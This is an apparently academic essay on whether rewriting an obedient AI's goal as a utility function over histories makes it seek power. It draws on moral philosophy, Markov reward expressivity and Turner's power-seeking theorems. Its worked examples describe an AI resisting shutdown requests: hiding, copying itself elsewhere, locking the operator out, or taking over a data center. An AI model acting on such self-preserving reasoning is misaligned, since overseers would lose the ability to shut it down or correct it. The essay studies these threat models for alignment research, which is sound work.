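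The first commenter objected that if someone temporarily disabled the robot's ability to twitch, it would take whatever actions let it twitch again soonest. It would perhaps get control of a repair drone, and it might acquire other resources along the way. The reply was that this cannot happen in the standard formal model, where every action is available at every step. When the commenter objected that people can interfere with real machines, the reply was that one could write a utility function for a fuller policy, such as twitching if possible and otherwise taking whichever action comes first alphabetically.

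Each side seems to have been right about the function it was discussing. A disabled robot that maximizes W would have a reason to get itself repaired, but one whose function came from the fuller policy would not. To know whether a rewriting is faithful, we therefore have to settle what the original goal requires when something prevents the agent from acting on it, which "Always twitch" doesn't specify.

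The shrinking weights also help with Raskolnikov, who foresees that he will give in to murderous urges later unless he kills someone now. He could avoid those later killings but won't, so an unweighted total of penalties favors killing one person today. If each day's penalty is weighted a third as much as the previous day's, killing today carries a penalty of 1 and giving in on every later day adds up to at most 1/2, so he refrains today. This function also stays the same from one day to the next, because the weights attach to dates and not to "now". That only partly answers Carl's complaint that a rigid rule needs a new utility function at every moment, since Raskolnikov would still accept a 10 percent risk of killing today to avoid a certain killing tomorrow (an expected penalty of 0.1 against 1/3). The weights are there only to reproduce his choices, since nobody believes that a murder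 on Monday is three times as bad as one on Tuesday.

### Why a faithful rewriting adds no power-seeking

A utility function over histories is a faithful rewriting of the obedient AI's goal only if the two require the same choices in every situation. If maximizing the function led the AI to break into a machine it would otherwise have left alone, the rewriting would not be faithful. So a faithful rewriting can't make an agent seek power where it would not have done so anyway.

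This holds for any function, however complicated, and doesn't rely on any theorem about power. A faithful function also preserves the reasons the original goal gave for acting. If Abe needs the bus fare to keep his promise, the function will still have him get the fare, and if a goal already gave an agent reason to take over a data center, the rewritten goal will too.

The argument is about agents that actually maximize the function, which trained systems may not do. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent can end up misaligned even with a correct reward function, for example because training stalls or the agent explores too little. A system trained on a function that correctly represents obedience might therefore still come to seek power. That failure would come from the training, so it would not be evidence that maximizing a utility function for obedience leads to seeking power.

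The general result about utility maximizers concerns what *most* utility functions of some kind favor. The obedient AI's function may well be of that kind, but we know it favors shutting down because we wrote it to match a policy of shutting down. A defender of the convergence argument could answer that the rewriting was only meant to show that the general result already covered the AI. Even so, the result gives us no reason to expect this AI to do anything other than shut down.

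A claim about most utility functions is more useful when we don't know the agent's policy, and we mostly don't know the policies of future AI systems. Rewriting a policy as a utility function over histories can't help there either, because any policy can be rewritten this way. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* goes on to argue against Shah, but it first points out that a property consistent with any behavior, safe or dangerous, cannot imply a dire risk to humanity.

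The reply restores the convergence result only with a further premise about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. Shah suggests one, that an agent which maximizes an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be relatively simple. He treats whether people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate question. Either premise might be true, but the fact that every policy maximizes some utility function doesn't support it. Supporting it would require evidence about how people build and train AI systems.

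## Where the rewriting fails or changes the goal

Shah's function exists for every policy, but only because it scores each action directly, given the whole history so far. Moral philosophers and engineers usually want a more informative function, such as one that ranks outcomes the same way from one choice to the next, or one that assigns a number to each state of the world. Some goals can't be faithfully rewritten under restrictions like these. Including more in the description of each outcome often fixes the problem, but the resulting function may no longer measure what the goal was about.

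### Brown's three conditions

Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) gives an exact account of which moral theories resist. Brown treats an act as the choice of a whole possible world. A moral theory then specifies, for each agent and each set of available worlds, which ones the agent may choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which, in every choice, the permitted options are the highest-ranked ones. (A complete ranking leaves no two worlds uncompared.) Brown proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

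- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same options, the theory permits them the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, the theory permits at least one option.
- Dominance: if the theory permits x and forbids y in one choice, it forbids y in every choice in which x is available.

Abe's constraint violates agent neutrality because, if Abe and Bert each had to choose which of them breaks a promise, Abe should choose Bert and Bert should choose Abe. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights allows dilemmas if it recognizes so many rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one.

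Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a version of utilitarianism that permits any option producing at least 80 percent as much well-being as the best one available.

| Well-being of the three options | Minimum (80% of the best) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

The option worth 100 is available and permitted in both choices, but the theory forbids the option worth 80 in one and permits it in the other. No fixed ranking of these two options is consistent with both verdicts.

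A common reply is that Brown's definition is too narrow because it excludes the agent-relative rankings on which most consequentializers rely. To include them, Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and an agent. But nobody has to choose between being Abe in one world and being Bert in another, so one could reorder those pairs without changing any of the theory's verdicts. Many rankings would then fit the theory, and Brown's definition requires exactly one. He accepts that agent-relative views are coherent and denies only that they fit the idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximize.

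That may be right about moral theories, but it is a weak objection to rewriting an AI's goal. Showing that one obedient AI is a maximizer requires a function for that AI alone, and agent neutrality doesn't restrict a single agent's choices. It also doesn't matter if many functions fit, since doubling every number in a utility function never changes which act it favors. But the conditions on dilemmas and dominance apply to a single agent as much as to many.

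### When every option is wrong

David has promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. He can call one of them or neither. On some theories, all three options are wrong. Suikkanen (2020) uses this case in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* to ask whether a ranking of outcomes can reproduce that verdict. An ordinary utility function cannot, because at least one of the three options always has the highest utility and so counts as permissible.

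Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so nobody needs to match them. Others change the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peterson's proposal to let the ranking run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option has another ranked above it. A utility function can't represent such a ranking, because numbers can't be ordered in a circle. The proposal also fits David's case badly. For each of his options to have another ranked above it, calling nobody would have to rank above calling his wife or above calling his friend.

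Suikkanen describes five strategies, which rely on incomparable values, satisficing, two rankings instead of one, variation in the norms, or a revised set of options. The simplest leaves some outcomes unranked against each other and forbids every option that doesn't rank at least as high as all the others. If keeping a promise and sparing someone pain are incomparable, an agent who has to choose between them faces a dilemma. But suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon tells you that she will suffer 20 years of excruciating pain if you turn up. The same incomparability makes this a dilemma, although you should obviously stay away. One can stipulate that the values are incomparable only within a certain range, but Suikkanen finds little support for this except that it puts the dilemmas in the right places. He thinks all five strategies face this problem. Brown has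 a more basic objection to forbidding unranked options. An option is one of the best if no other is better, so a consequentialist has to permit it.

Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, proposes ranking impossible actions along with possible ones. In David's case, one could give 0 to calling both people at five, −1 to calling one and −2 to calling neither. David can't call both, so everything he can do is wrong, but calling neither is worse. This version does use ordinary numbers, and an agent that maximizes them over its real options will call one person. An AI in a dilemma always does something, even if it only sits idle, so a utility function can match its behavior without impossible options or any other special device. Such a device is needed only to preserve the verdict that the behavior was wrong.

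### Acting for the right reasons

A virtuous customer pays for her coffee because she owes the money. Parfit's gangster also pays for his coffee, but not for that reason. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley argues that Aristotelians and Kantians would judge the two acts differently. Both people do the right thing, but for an Aristotelian only the customer acts justly, and for a Kantian only she acts from duty. Hurley holds that these verdicts are about the acts themselves, not just the people's character.

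If the consequentializer includes only the payment in the outcome, the ranking does not reproduce the verdict that the gangster fails to act as duty requires. If the consequentializer also includes the reason for the payment, the verdicts match, but the best outcome is now that someone does the right act for the reasons the original theory approves. Hurley thinks this merely repeats the theory and adds that acting rightly is the best thing that can happen. He does not object to people who, like Lazar, restate a theory only for practical purposes.

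The argument is strong against the claim that Kantians were consequentialists all along. It matters less for predicting what an agent will do, because agents with different reasons usually act differently in some situation. Hurley's gangster would pick a pocket to get the money, keep any excess change, and walk out halfway through paying if he learned that the security camera was broken. A function fitted to the customer's full policy would rule out all of this. If two agents would act alike after every possible history, the same function fits both, whatever their reasons, and it is enough to determine whether they will seek power, though not whether they act well.

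### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. If someone accepts an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent, should they shoot him?

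One could give every violation a utility of negative infinity. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) adopts a model from Colyvan, Cox and Steele that does this, for convenience. But then an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent person scores below every act with no such chance, however much good the risky act would do. If every option carries some such chance, they all tie, as they did under the infinite penalty for lying.

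No finite penalty has the same effect. Suppose a violation subtracts L points and a risky act gains 1 point whether or not a violation occurs. If p is the probability of a violation, the act's expected utility is 1 − pL, which is negative only if L is greater than 1/p. For a one-in-a-million chance, L must exceed a million. Whatever L is, some risk is small enough for the agent to take. So no real-valued utility function can represent an absolute prohibition on every risk by assigning a penalty to violations.

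An agent could instead rank options by the probability of a violation and consider other things only to break ties. This avoids infinite numbers, but the agent will still sacrifice anything else for the slightest reduction in risk. If the prohibition covers the agent's whole future, the agent may behave like Bostrom's, which keeps using resources to recount its 32 paperclips. The way an agent handles risk can therefore lead it to seek resources to satisfy a constraint, even though an agent certain of the facts could satisfy the same constraint by doing nothing.

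A natural alternative is a threshold, which forbids an act only if the chance of a violation is above some limit. Tarsney notes that any particular limit looks arbitrary, since it is odd for a 27 percent chance to be fine and a 28 percent chance forbidden. Jackson and Smith object that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. With a limit of 5 percent, an agent may perform either of two independent acts that each carry a 4 percent chance of a violation, but not both, because the chance of at least one violation would be 7.84 percent (1 − 0.96²). After 20 such acts, it would be about 56 percent. Similarly, if there are two skiers, each threatening a different group, the agent may have to shoot each of them and yet be forbidden to shoot both.

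Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold view avoids these dilemmas if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 4 percent chance that he is innocent, but nobody can object to the combined 7.84 percent. This seems a good answer for two skiers, but it is less clear how it would help if both acts endangered the same person, who could object to the total risk.

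Tarsney tries to derive the limit from stochastic dominance instead of choosing it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help Petunia paint her house at the same time. Painting is worth +∞ if you promised and 5 if you didn't, while the game is worth −∞ if you promised and 20 if you didn't. If the chance that you promised is at least 50 percent, painting dominates, because it is at least as likely as the game to be worth 20 or more and is certain to be worth at least 5. Below 50 percent, neither option dominates.

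This gives a principled threshold only because keeping a promise counts as infinitely good. If keeping the promise merely avoids a penalty, so that painting is worth 5 whether or not you promised, painting dominates only when you are certain that you promised. The argument gives no useful limit for constraints that work entirely by penalties, like the ones in the functions for honoring a value or keeping a constraint.

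One can still write a real-valued function over histories for an agent with a 5 percent limit, by subtracting a point whenever it performs an act above the limit. Two separate 4 percent acts then cost nothing, while a single decision to do both costs a point. The function matches the agent's choices, but it now penalizes exceeding a limit, and no longer penalizes killing innocent people. (An agent that weighs a finite penalty against the benefits avoids the problem with combinations, but it no longer has an absolute prohibition.)

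### Choices that depend on the menu

Ordinary good manners also violate dominance. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) discusses an example from Amartya Sen (1993) in which a guest chooses among a big, a medium and a small slice of cake. Politeness rules out only the biggest slice available, so the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice is removed, the medium one becomes the biggest, and the guest may take only the small one. No single ranking of the slices fits both choices, because the first requires medium and small to be tied and the second requires small to rank above medium.

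An AI could have a goal with this structure, such as never accepting the broadest access on offer. It may then choose editing rights over read-only access when administrator rights are also on offer, but not when those two are the only options. No function that assigns one number to each level of access fits both choices.

The obvious repair is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that taking the medium slice when it is the biggest counts as a different outcome from taking it when a bigger one is left. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2023) thinks realistic models need such descriptions anyway, because people care about whether taking a biscuit would be polite. This seems right for the guest, who cares about not being greedy. But Dietrich and List show that if nothing limits the method, it can represent any verdicts. Once the description of an option includes the entire context of choice,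 no option occurs in two contexts, so no two verdicts can conflict. One can then simply rank the permitted options above the forbidden ones in each context. They find such a ranking completely uninformative.

They prefer to keep options and contexts apart and to state which properties matter. A slice is the biggest on offer only in relation to its context, so on their account the guest's rule is not consequentialist. They also think the conventional definition conflates two conditions, though a theory could meet one without the other: that only an option's own properties matter, and that the ranking is transitive. (In a transitive ranking, if x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.)

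A utility function over histories can represent preferences that depend on the menu, provided that the agent observes its options. The history then includes the menu, so the function can subtract a point for taking the medium slice of cake after seeing only a small and a medium one, but not after seeing a large one too. This can also make the menu itself worth controlling. A guest who loves cake but never takes the biggest slice has a reason to get the host to cut an even bigger one, because the guest can then take the slice that was previously the biggest.

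### Tasks that state-by-state rewards cannot express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. Engineers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, rather than on the whole history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks that specify a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, and proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

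One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. For instance, a robot visits the kitchen and then the office every night and should leave the light on in exactly one of them. The state records only which room the robot is in. Let K₁ and K₀ be the rewards for leaving the kitchen light on and off, and O₁ and O₀ the corresponding rewards for the office.

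| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen on, office off | K₁ + O₀ | Yes |
| Kitchen off, office on | K₀ + O₁ | Yes |
| Both on | K₁ + O₁ | No |
| Both off | K₀ + O₀ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to K₁ + K₀ + O₁ + O₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones, because their combined total would then be larger. One could reward "kitchen on, office off" alone, but that would impose a preference the task doesn't contain.

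*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of acceptable actions in each state. Any mixture of two optimal policies must therefore also be optimal. As a result, no Markov reward can express another of Abel and colleagues' tasks, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

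Such tasks arise even when nobody constructs them deliberately. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express only some of these sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A faithful rewriting would need a single reward that works in all of them.

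Many non-promotional goals depend on the past. The robot's task depends on what it did in the kitchen, and Abe's goal depends on what he promised his friend last week. One solution is to add the missing information to the state. If the robot's state in the office records what it did in the kitchen, a reward for doing the opposite is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing richer states can resolve one of the known counterexamples. But someone who wants to rewrite every goal this way can't know in advance which past events will matter, and the only state sure to include them all is the entire history.

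A utility function this general has to cover a very large number of histories, already more than a billion after 30 choices between two actions. Abel and colleagues doubted that rewards over histories are a reasonable target for learning and left them for later work.

One of their counterexamples also holds for utility functions over whole histories. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, they earn the same total reward, so no reward can make one better than the other. A function over histories has the same problem. If nobody ever asks an AI to shut down, a policy of obeying such requests and a policy of refusing them produce the same history and get the same score. Capturing the difference requires the AI's policy to be the best one after every possible history, including those that have no chance of occurring.

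## What the power-seeking theorems prove for states and for histories

Defenders of the convergence argument want the obedient AI's utility function to fall under a general result about what most utility functions favor. The best-known such result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that in many environments, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown. The proof counts outcomes, so its conclusion depends on which outcomes we count as different.

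### Permuted variants

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or an apple. Suppose a utility function gives 10 to the ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, so that going left is best. The same three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, so the function has six permuted variants, including the original.

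| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six variants, and the same holds for any three different numbers. Suppose the ghost has the highest utility, so going left is best. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Repeating a swap undoes it, so the same swap never turns two different variants into the same one. The two swaps also never produce the same variant as each other, because they put the highest number in different places. Every variant that favors going left therefore has at least two partners of its own that favor going right.

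The general argument has the same form. Suppose there are n swaps, each of which turns any variant that strictly favors the smaller set of options into one that strictly favors the larger set, and no two swaps ever produce the same variant. If L variants strictly favor the smaller set, at least nL strictly favor the larger one. The share that strictly favors the smaller set is then at most L/(L + nL), which is 1/(n + 1). In the remaining variants, at least n/(n + 1) of the total, the best option in the larger set is at least as good as the best option in the smaller set.

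The word "weakly" allows for ties. A function that assigns 7 to everything has only one variant, itself, and makes going left and going right equally good, so it counts as weakly preferring both.

Unlike Bostrom's argument, the count doesn't rely on the idea that survival helps agents achieve their goals. Turner and Tadepalli show that the count holds for any way of making decisions that the swaps can redirect, whether or not it maximizes anything. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times out of three. An agent that always heads for the ending with the *lowest* utility survives under four of the six variants in the table. Both results follow because two endings are on the right and one is on the left. The count doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever its utility function is, because no swap will redirect it.

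### Containing a copy

Each ending in the Pac-Man example is a single state. Over a longer period, an agent's options are patterns of visits to many states, and Turner and colleagues need a way to compare sets of these patterns. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states and actions in which the next state depends, possibly with some randomness, only on the present state and the action. The agent receives a reward for each state it visits. Later rewards are discounted, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

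In this model, one set of options contains a copy of another if we can swap states in pairs so that every pattern of visits in the second set becomes a pattern in the first. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and can't return. Each room has an upper and a lower spot. In the left room, the agent can stay at the lower spot or keep moving between the two. In the right room, it can do either of these or stay at the upper spot. The right room's options contain a copy of the left room's, because we can swap each spot on the left with the matching spot on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that in such a case, whatever the discount rate, going right is best for at least as many variants as going left.

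That is a weaker guarantee than the one for Pac-Man, because there is only one swap. Having more options on the right is also not enough for the right to contain a copy of the left. Suppose each option on the left is a coin toss between two outcomes, and each option on the right is a draw among three equally likely outcomes. Swapping outcomes can't turn a two-way lottery into a three-way one, so the theorem doesn't apply, even with two options on the left and a million on the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their condition hard to satisfy.

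The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, because only the states they end up in affect that average. The model often represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in either of two other states, then for most reward functions the best policy ends up somewhere other than shutdown. The same result applies to any other single state where the agent could stay forever. For example, a robot that maximizes its average reward tends not to stay forever on one particular spot in a room, although it may well cross that spot. It can't pass through a terminal state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

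### What "power" means here

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the expected value of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onward. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

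Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent can only get the shutdown state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the power of that state is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. An action is power-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

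In this sense an agent can gain power without gaining any authority over people. Thorstad points out that an agent might want to be in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that give enough weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad, drawing on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, adds that disempowering people might remove some of an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

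Seeking power can also be suboptimal for most reward functions, as in an environment that Turner and colleagues construct. This is possible because power is an average over reward functions. A few functions under which the agent can get a lot of reward can raise that average, whereas a claim about most functions counts each one equally.

### Comply or resist

So far, we have assigned rewards to states. Non-promotional goals are rewritten as utility functions over whole histories, so we need to redo the count for histories.

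Suppose an AI system controls a lamp with two buttons, one for red and one for green. The operator asks it to shut down. If it complies, the operator disconnects the lamp, which stays dark from then on. If it resists, the lamp stays connected. The system then presses a button twice. After resisting, each press sets the color of the lamp. After complying, it can still press the buttons, but nothing happens. (A system that had really shut down would not press anything, but formal models usually give the agent an action at every step.)

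There are at least three ways to say what the system's utility depends on:

- The final state: the last color of the lamp. Complying leads to dark, and resisting can lead to red or green.
- The observation history: the sequence of colors the system sees. Complying leads to dark-dark. Resisting can lead to red-red, red-green, green-red or green-green.
- The action-observation history: the sequence of colors together with everything the system did. There are four ways to press the buttons after complying and four after resisting, so there are four histories on each side.

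If each outcome's utility is drawn at random, independently of the others, every outcome has the same chance of having the highest utility. The best first move is the one that leads to the highest-utility outcome, so the probability that resisting is best equals the share of outcomes that resisting can lead to.

| Utility depends on | Outcomes after complying | Outcomes after resisting | Chance that resisting is best | With k later choices |
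|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 2^k/(2^k + 1) |
| Action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Counting permuted variants gives the same shares. There are 120 ways to assign five different numbers to the five observation histories. In 24 of them the highest number goes to dark-dark, and in the other 96 the system should resist.

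The gap between the first two rows grows quickly with the number of later choices. With ten later choices instead of two, resisting is best for 1,024 out of 1,025 random functions over observation histories, but still for only two out of three functions over final states. This is because each added choice doubles the number of possible observation histories, while the lamp still ends up either red or green.

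Adding up rewards along the way would not remove this difference between states and histories. If the system receives a fixed reward for each color every time it sees that color, red-green earns one red reward and one green reward, and at least one of red-red and green-green earns as much or more. The mixed sequences are therefore never the only best ones, and resisting is best exactly when red or green has a higher reward than dark, which again has a probability of 2/3. A utility function over whole histories, however, can give red-green the highest utility of all.

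When the discount rate is 0, an agent cares only about the next state. Turner and colleagues note that, with random rewards, their agent is then equally likely to go left or right. The same goes for a ranking that depends only on whether the system obeys the present request, because it distinguishes only two outcomes, obeying and refusing, and there is one on each side.

### A screen with 10,000 pixels

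Turner made the same comparison in 2021 with a larger example. An agent watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. Flipping the first pixel at the first step makes it lose all control over what it sees afterwards, while flipping the second pixel instead lets it keep control for the remaining 49 steps.

With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the agent that keeps control has 10,000 choices at each of those steps, and so 10,000^49, or 10^196, possible sequences of images, compared with one for the agent that loses control. For any utility function over observation histories, keeping control is therefore at least as good as losing it under at least 10^196/(10^196 + 1) of the permuted variants. Even if the first move only limited the agent to two of the pixels from then on, leaving 2^49 (about 560 trillion) possible sequences, keeping full control would allow more than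 10^181 times as many.

For final states the result is again weaker. Turner used a 2 by 2 pixel image, which gives the agent about 3 × 10^29 sequences if it keeps control. These sequences can end in at most 16 different images, so Turner put the share of reward functions that favor keeping control at 16/17. The correct share is 8/9, because the agent flips exactly one pixel at every step. After 50 steps the image must therefore differ from the original in an even number of pixels, and only 8 of the 16 images do.

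For action-observation histories, each first move is followed by the same number of action sequences, whether or not the actions have any effect. For every variant of a utility function that strictly favors one move, another variant strictly favors the other. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence is strong for observation histories, moderate for states and nonexistent for action-observation histories.

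### Which histories the rewriting needs

Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. In an online discussion about building AI systems that accept correction, one commenter used them to argue that preferences over histories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. If so, rewriting the obedient AI's goal as a function over histories would put it in a class where instrumental convergence is stronger than the kind Bostrom's critics had to answer. The other side can reply that utility functions over action-observation histories show no overall tendency toward or away from power-seeking.

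Rewriting a goal generally requires histories that include actions, because Shah's function and the penalty functions both score what the agent does. An agent's observations sometimes reveal what it did, as when the lamp goes dark because the system complied. But an agent can also break a promise without observing any effect, and then no function over observation histories alone can penalize it. Rewritten goals therefore generally belong in the third row of the table, which favors the counter-reply.

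The strong result for observation histories is also fragile. Suppose a display next to the lamp shows which button the system pressed last, and keeps working after the operator disconnects the lamp. Complying now allows four observation histories, because the display can show red-red, red-green, green-red or green-green while the lamp stays dark. Resisting still allows four, so the chance that resisting is best drops from 4/5 to 1/2, although the system has as much control over the lamp as before. In general, if each observation records the previous action, the second kind of utility function becomes the third and the convergence disappears. A complete log of past actions in the final state would do the same to the result for states.

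One critic of the theorems found it absurd that an action log that influences nothing else in a large and complex world should determine whether AI systems in that world tend to seek power. Turner replied that the log does matter for goals that can depend on it, because it is very unusual. Unlike a security camera, it keeps recording the agent's choices even after someone has blown the agent up.

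The point about cameras is fair, but it also counts against the counter-reply. The third row comes out even only because it includes four histories that differ in which dead buttons the system pressed after it had supposedly shut down. If shutting down really ends the system's activity, there is one action-observation history after complying and four after resisting, so resisting is best for 4/5 of random functions, just as it is for observation histories. Someone might care about never pressing a forbidden button even when it isn't connected to anything, but it is harder to think of a reason to care about what a machine does after it has been switched off.

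A class of utility functions can therefore fit every pattern of behavior and still favor power, contrary to the usual counter-reply. If the record stops at shutdown, every policy still has a function over action-observation histories that fits it, but most functions in the class favor resisting shutdown. This convergence disappears only when resisting and accepting shutdown lead to equally many outcomes, and widening the class doesn't guarantee that.

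The third row also depends on the AI having only one way to resist. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can go down, go up, go left, go right or jump. If each move has its own reward, then for at least four-fifths of the variants of any reward function, some move other than going down is at least as good as going down. The same is true of each of the other four moves, so the result doesn't distinguish going down from them. Similarly, if the AI could resist by hiding, by copying itself elsewhere or by locking the operator out, it would resist in 12 action-observation histories and comply in 4. Some way of resisting would be best for 3/4 of random functions, but each way would be no more likely to be best than complying.

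| How we count, with two later choices | After complying | After resisting | Chance that resisting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors of the lamp | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Colors, with a display of the last button | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Actions and colors | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Actions and colors, but the system stops acting at shutdown | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Actions and colors, with three ways to resist | 4 | 12 | 3/4 |

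Drawing finer distinctions between outcomes changes the shares only when we divide one side more finely than the other. If we split every outcome in two, 1 against 4 becomes 2 against 8, and the larger side's share stays at 4/5.

### The variants of an obedient function

Random numbers poorly represent the functions that the rewriting produces. A penalty function for a constraint typically takes only two values, 0 and −1, so ties are common. We can count the variants of such a function directly.

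In the lamp example, the obedient AI has four action-observation histories in which it complies and four in which it resists. Its utility function gives 0 to each of the first four and −1 to each of the others. These eight scores can be distributed over the histories in 70 ways. Complying is strictly best in only one of them, where all the 0s go to histories in which the AI complies. Resisting is strictly best in only one other. In the remaining 68, each option has at least one history that scores 0, so it makes no difference which the AI chooses.

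Over observation histories, the same goal gives 0 to dark-dark and −1 to the other four sequences. Of this function's five variants, one favors complying and four favor resisting.

| Function for the obedient AI | Favor complying | Favor resisting | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over observation histories | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Over action-observation histories | 1 | 1 | 68 |

Both functions make the system comply in this example, but which one we write down determines whether most of the variants would make it resist. The theorem is true in both cases. Of the 70 variants over action-observation histories, 69 rank resisting at least as high as complying, but 69 also rank complying at least as high as resisting.

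Constraints that are easy to keep produce even more ties. Suppose a constraint rules out only one of the eight action-observation histories. Every variant then leaves at least one acceptable history on each side, so all eight are indifferent. If the constraint instead rules out one of the five observation histories, one variant puts the −1 on dark-dark and so favors resisting, while the other four are indifferent. Anthropic's hard constraints resemble these cases more than the obedience function, since almost anything Claude might do satisfies them. For such constraints, a guarantee that most variants *weakly* prefer to keep options open can hold even if nearly all of them are indifferent.

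The guarantee is much more informative about utility functions that rank one history above all others. A goal of producing as much of something as possible often has this form, since one history usually contains more of it than any other.

### Half of the functions still resist

Equal counts of histories are no reason to expect safe behavior. If there are four action-observation histories on each side, half of all random utility functions favor resisting shutdown. Full compliance becomes less likely when requests are repeated. Suppose the system receives ten requests, can comply with or refuse each one, and in the model keeps acting either way. There are 1,024 possible sequences of responses, each equally likely to be the best, so a system with a random utility function over these sequences would comply with all ten requests in only one of 1,024 cases.

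An agent with a random utility function over action-observation histories would also be bad at holding on to power. Turner says the best behavior under such functions looks like random twitching. If taking over a data center required 20 particular choices in a row, with two options each time, about one random function in a million would favor that sequence. A function that assigned high utility to controlling the data center itself would favor all 20 steps, because each is necessary. So the agent with the random function would probably refuse some shutdown requests but probably wouldn't carry out a long plan to prevent them.

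### Dreamland

Thorstad gives a case in which the count favors giving up control. An agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Inside Dreamland the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Every state is harmless. The agent might be counting its first sheep in one and its second in another. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the theorem, entering Dreamland is best for at least as many variants as entering either room.

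We can do the same to the lamp. Suppose that after complying the system can display any one of ten numbered sheep at each step, where before it saw only darkness. Complying now leads to ten final states and resisting to two, so resisting is best for only 1/6 of random functions, down from 2/3. For observation histories, there are 100 sequences of sheep and four sequences of colors, so the share falls from 4/5 to 1/26. With ten later choices, it falls to about one in ten million. Counting histories increases the advantage of whichever side has more distinct continuations, so it strengthens the case for power-seeking only when resisting has more, as it did in the original example.

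Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then building a Dreamland and telling AI systems about it would be an easy remedy for the danger they describe. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

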